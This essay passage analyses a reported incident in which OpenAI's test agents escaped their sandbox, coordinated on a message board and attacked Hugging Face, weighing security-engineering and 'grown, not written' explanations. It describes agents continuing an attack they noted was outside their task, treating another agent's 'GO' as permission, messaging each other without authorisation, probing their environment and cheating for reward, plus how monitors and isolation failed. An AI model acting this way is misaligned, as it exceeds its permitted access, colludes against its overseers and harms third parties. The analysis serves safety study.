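*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predates these events, but its argument fits much of what happened. OpenAI neglected at least two of the older engineering methods it recommends, least privilege and circuit breakers. The models were good at hacking, yet OpenAI ran their code on machines connected to a shared service that could reach the internet. Nothing automatically stopped the agents when they began to misuse that service.

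One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. As with Ariane 5, the necessary information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

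Ordinary measures worked when people applied them, which is the best evidence for this reading. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access. AISI's general security monitoring caught its agents, and a careful maintainer kept the malicious code out. OpenAI later ran its monitors, which read a model's reasoning as it works, on records of the incident. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. But METR found little sign that the agents tried to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor would have had something to detect.

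The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes much the same argument. It describes only the operator's speed and autonomy as new, and it recommends isolating whatever executes code, limiting what credentials allow, and monitoring how machines use those credentials.

Security engineers use several layers of protection because they expect unknown flaws, and people who study computer viruses already assume that the program under test is hostile. These practices partly answer the objection that OpenAI had tested its sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. The harder problem is that least privilege requires somebody to know what access a task needs. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use it to approach strangers.

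### The "grown, not written" reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and so can't rely on training to produce the aims they intended. On this view, when a company blocks one way around its system's limits, it doesn't change whatever made the system look for one, and a more capable successor will look again and find a better way.

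The security failures explain how the agents got as far as they did, but not why hundreds of them attempted the attack when their instructions ruled it out. Agents repeatedly noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then carried on. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

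OpenAI traces some of this to training. It had taught its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes this generalised into contacting other agents without permission. During one training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI's monitors recorded rising rates of unauthorised messages between agents and of attempts to probe the surrounding system. Training had rewarded some of that probing when it led to successful cheating. This resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, though these agents had far more ways to act on what they had learned.

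AISI's results support this reading because agents went beyond their limits even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The other explanation is weak for those runs. In other runs, agents had received a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by permitted means, which might excuse a search for other routes.

Other facts fit less well with the idea that training gave these systems a settled drive to win at any cost. Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left, and at least one acted to stop a transfer of private data. In a test it designed afterwards, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, so the tendency depends too much on the setting to be much like a fixed goal.

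A hundredfold reduction might not be enough where agents can share what they find. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, seven still would, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. Seven agents are less likely to find each other, though.

Part of the trouble also came from flawed specifications, which people could have spotted in advance. A scoring system that rewards cheating is badly specified, as is a test full of impossible tasks that gives no credit for reporting them as impossible. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping, and to train them to distrust instructions from other agents. If this works in situations unlike those in training, the behaviour was easier to correct than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Retraining other models has had uneven results, so it makes sense to wait for evidence.

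One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. That is a forecast about stronger systems, which this incident can't confirm. The agents in the July attack were pursuing a test score, made many mistakes and lost access to Hugging Face when the company shut them out.

Companies that isolate their agents properly and watch them as they work will provide a fairer test of the two readings. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, escapes should become rare and stay rare as models improve. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, each stronger generation will get through barriers that contained the previous one.
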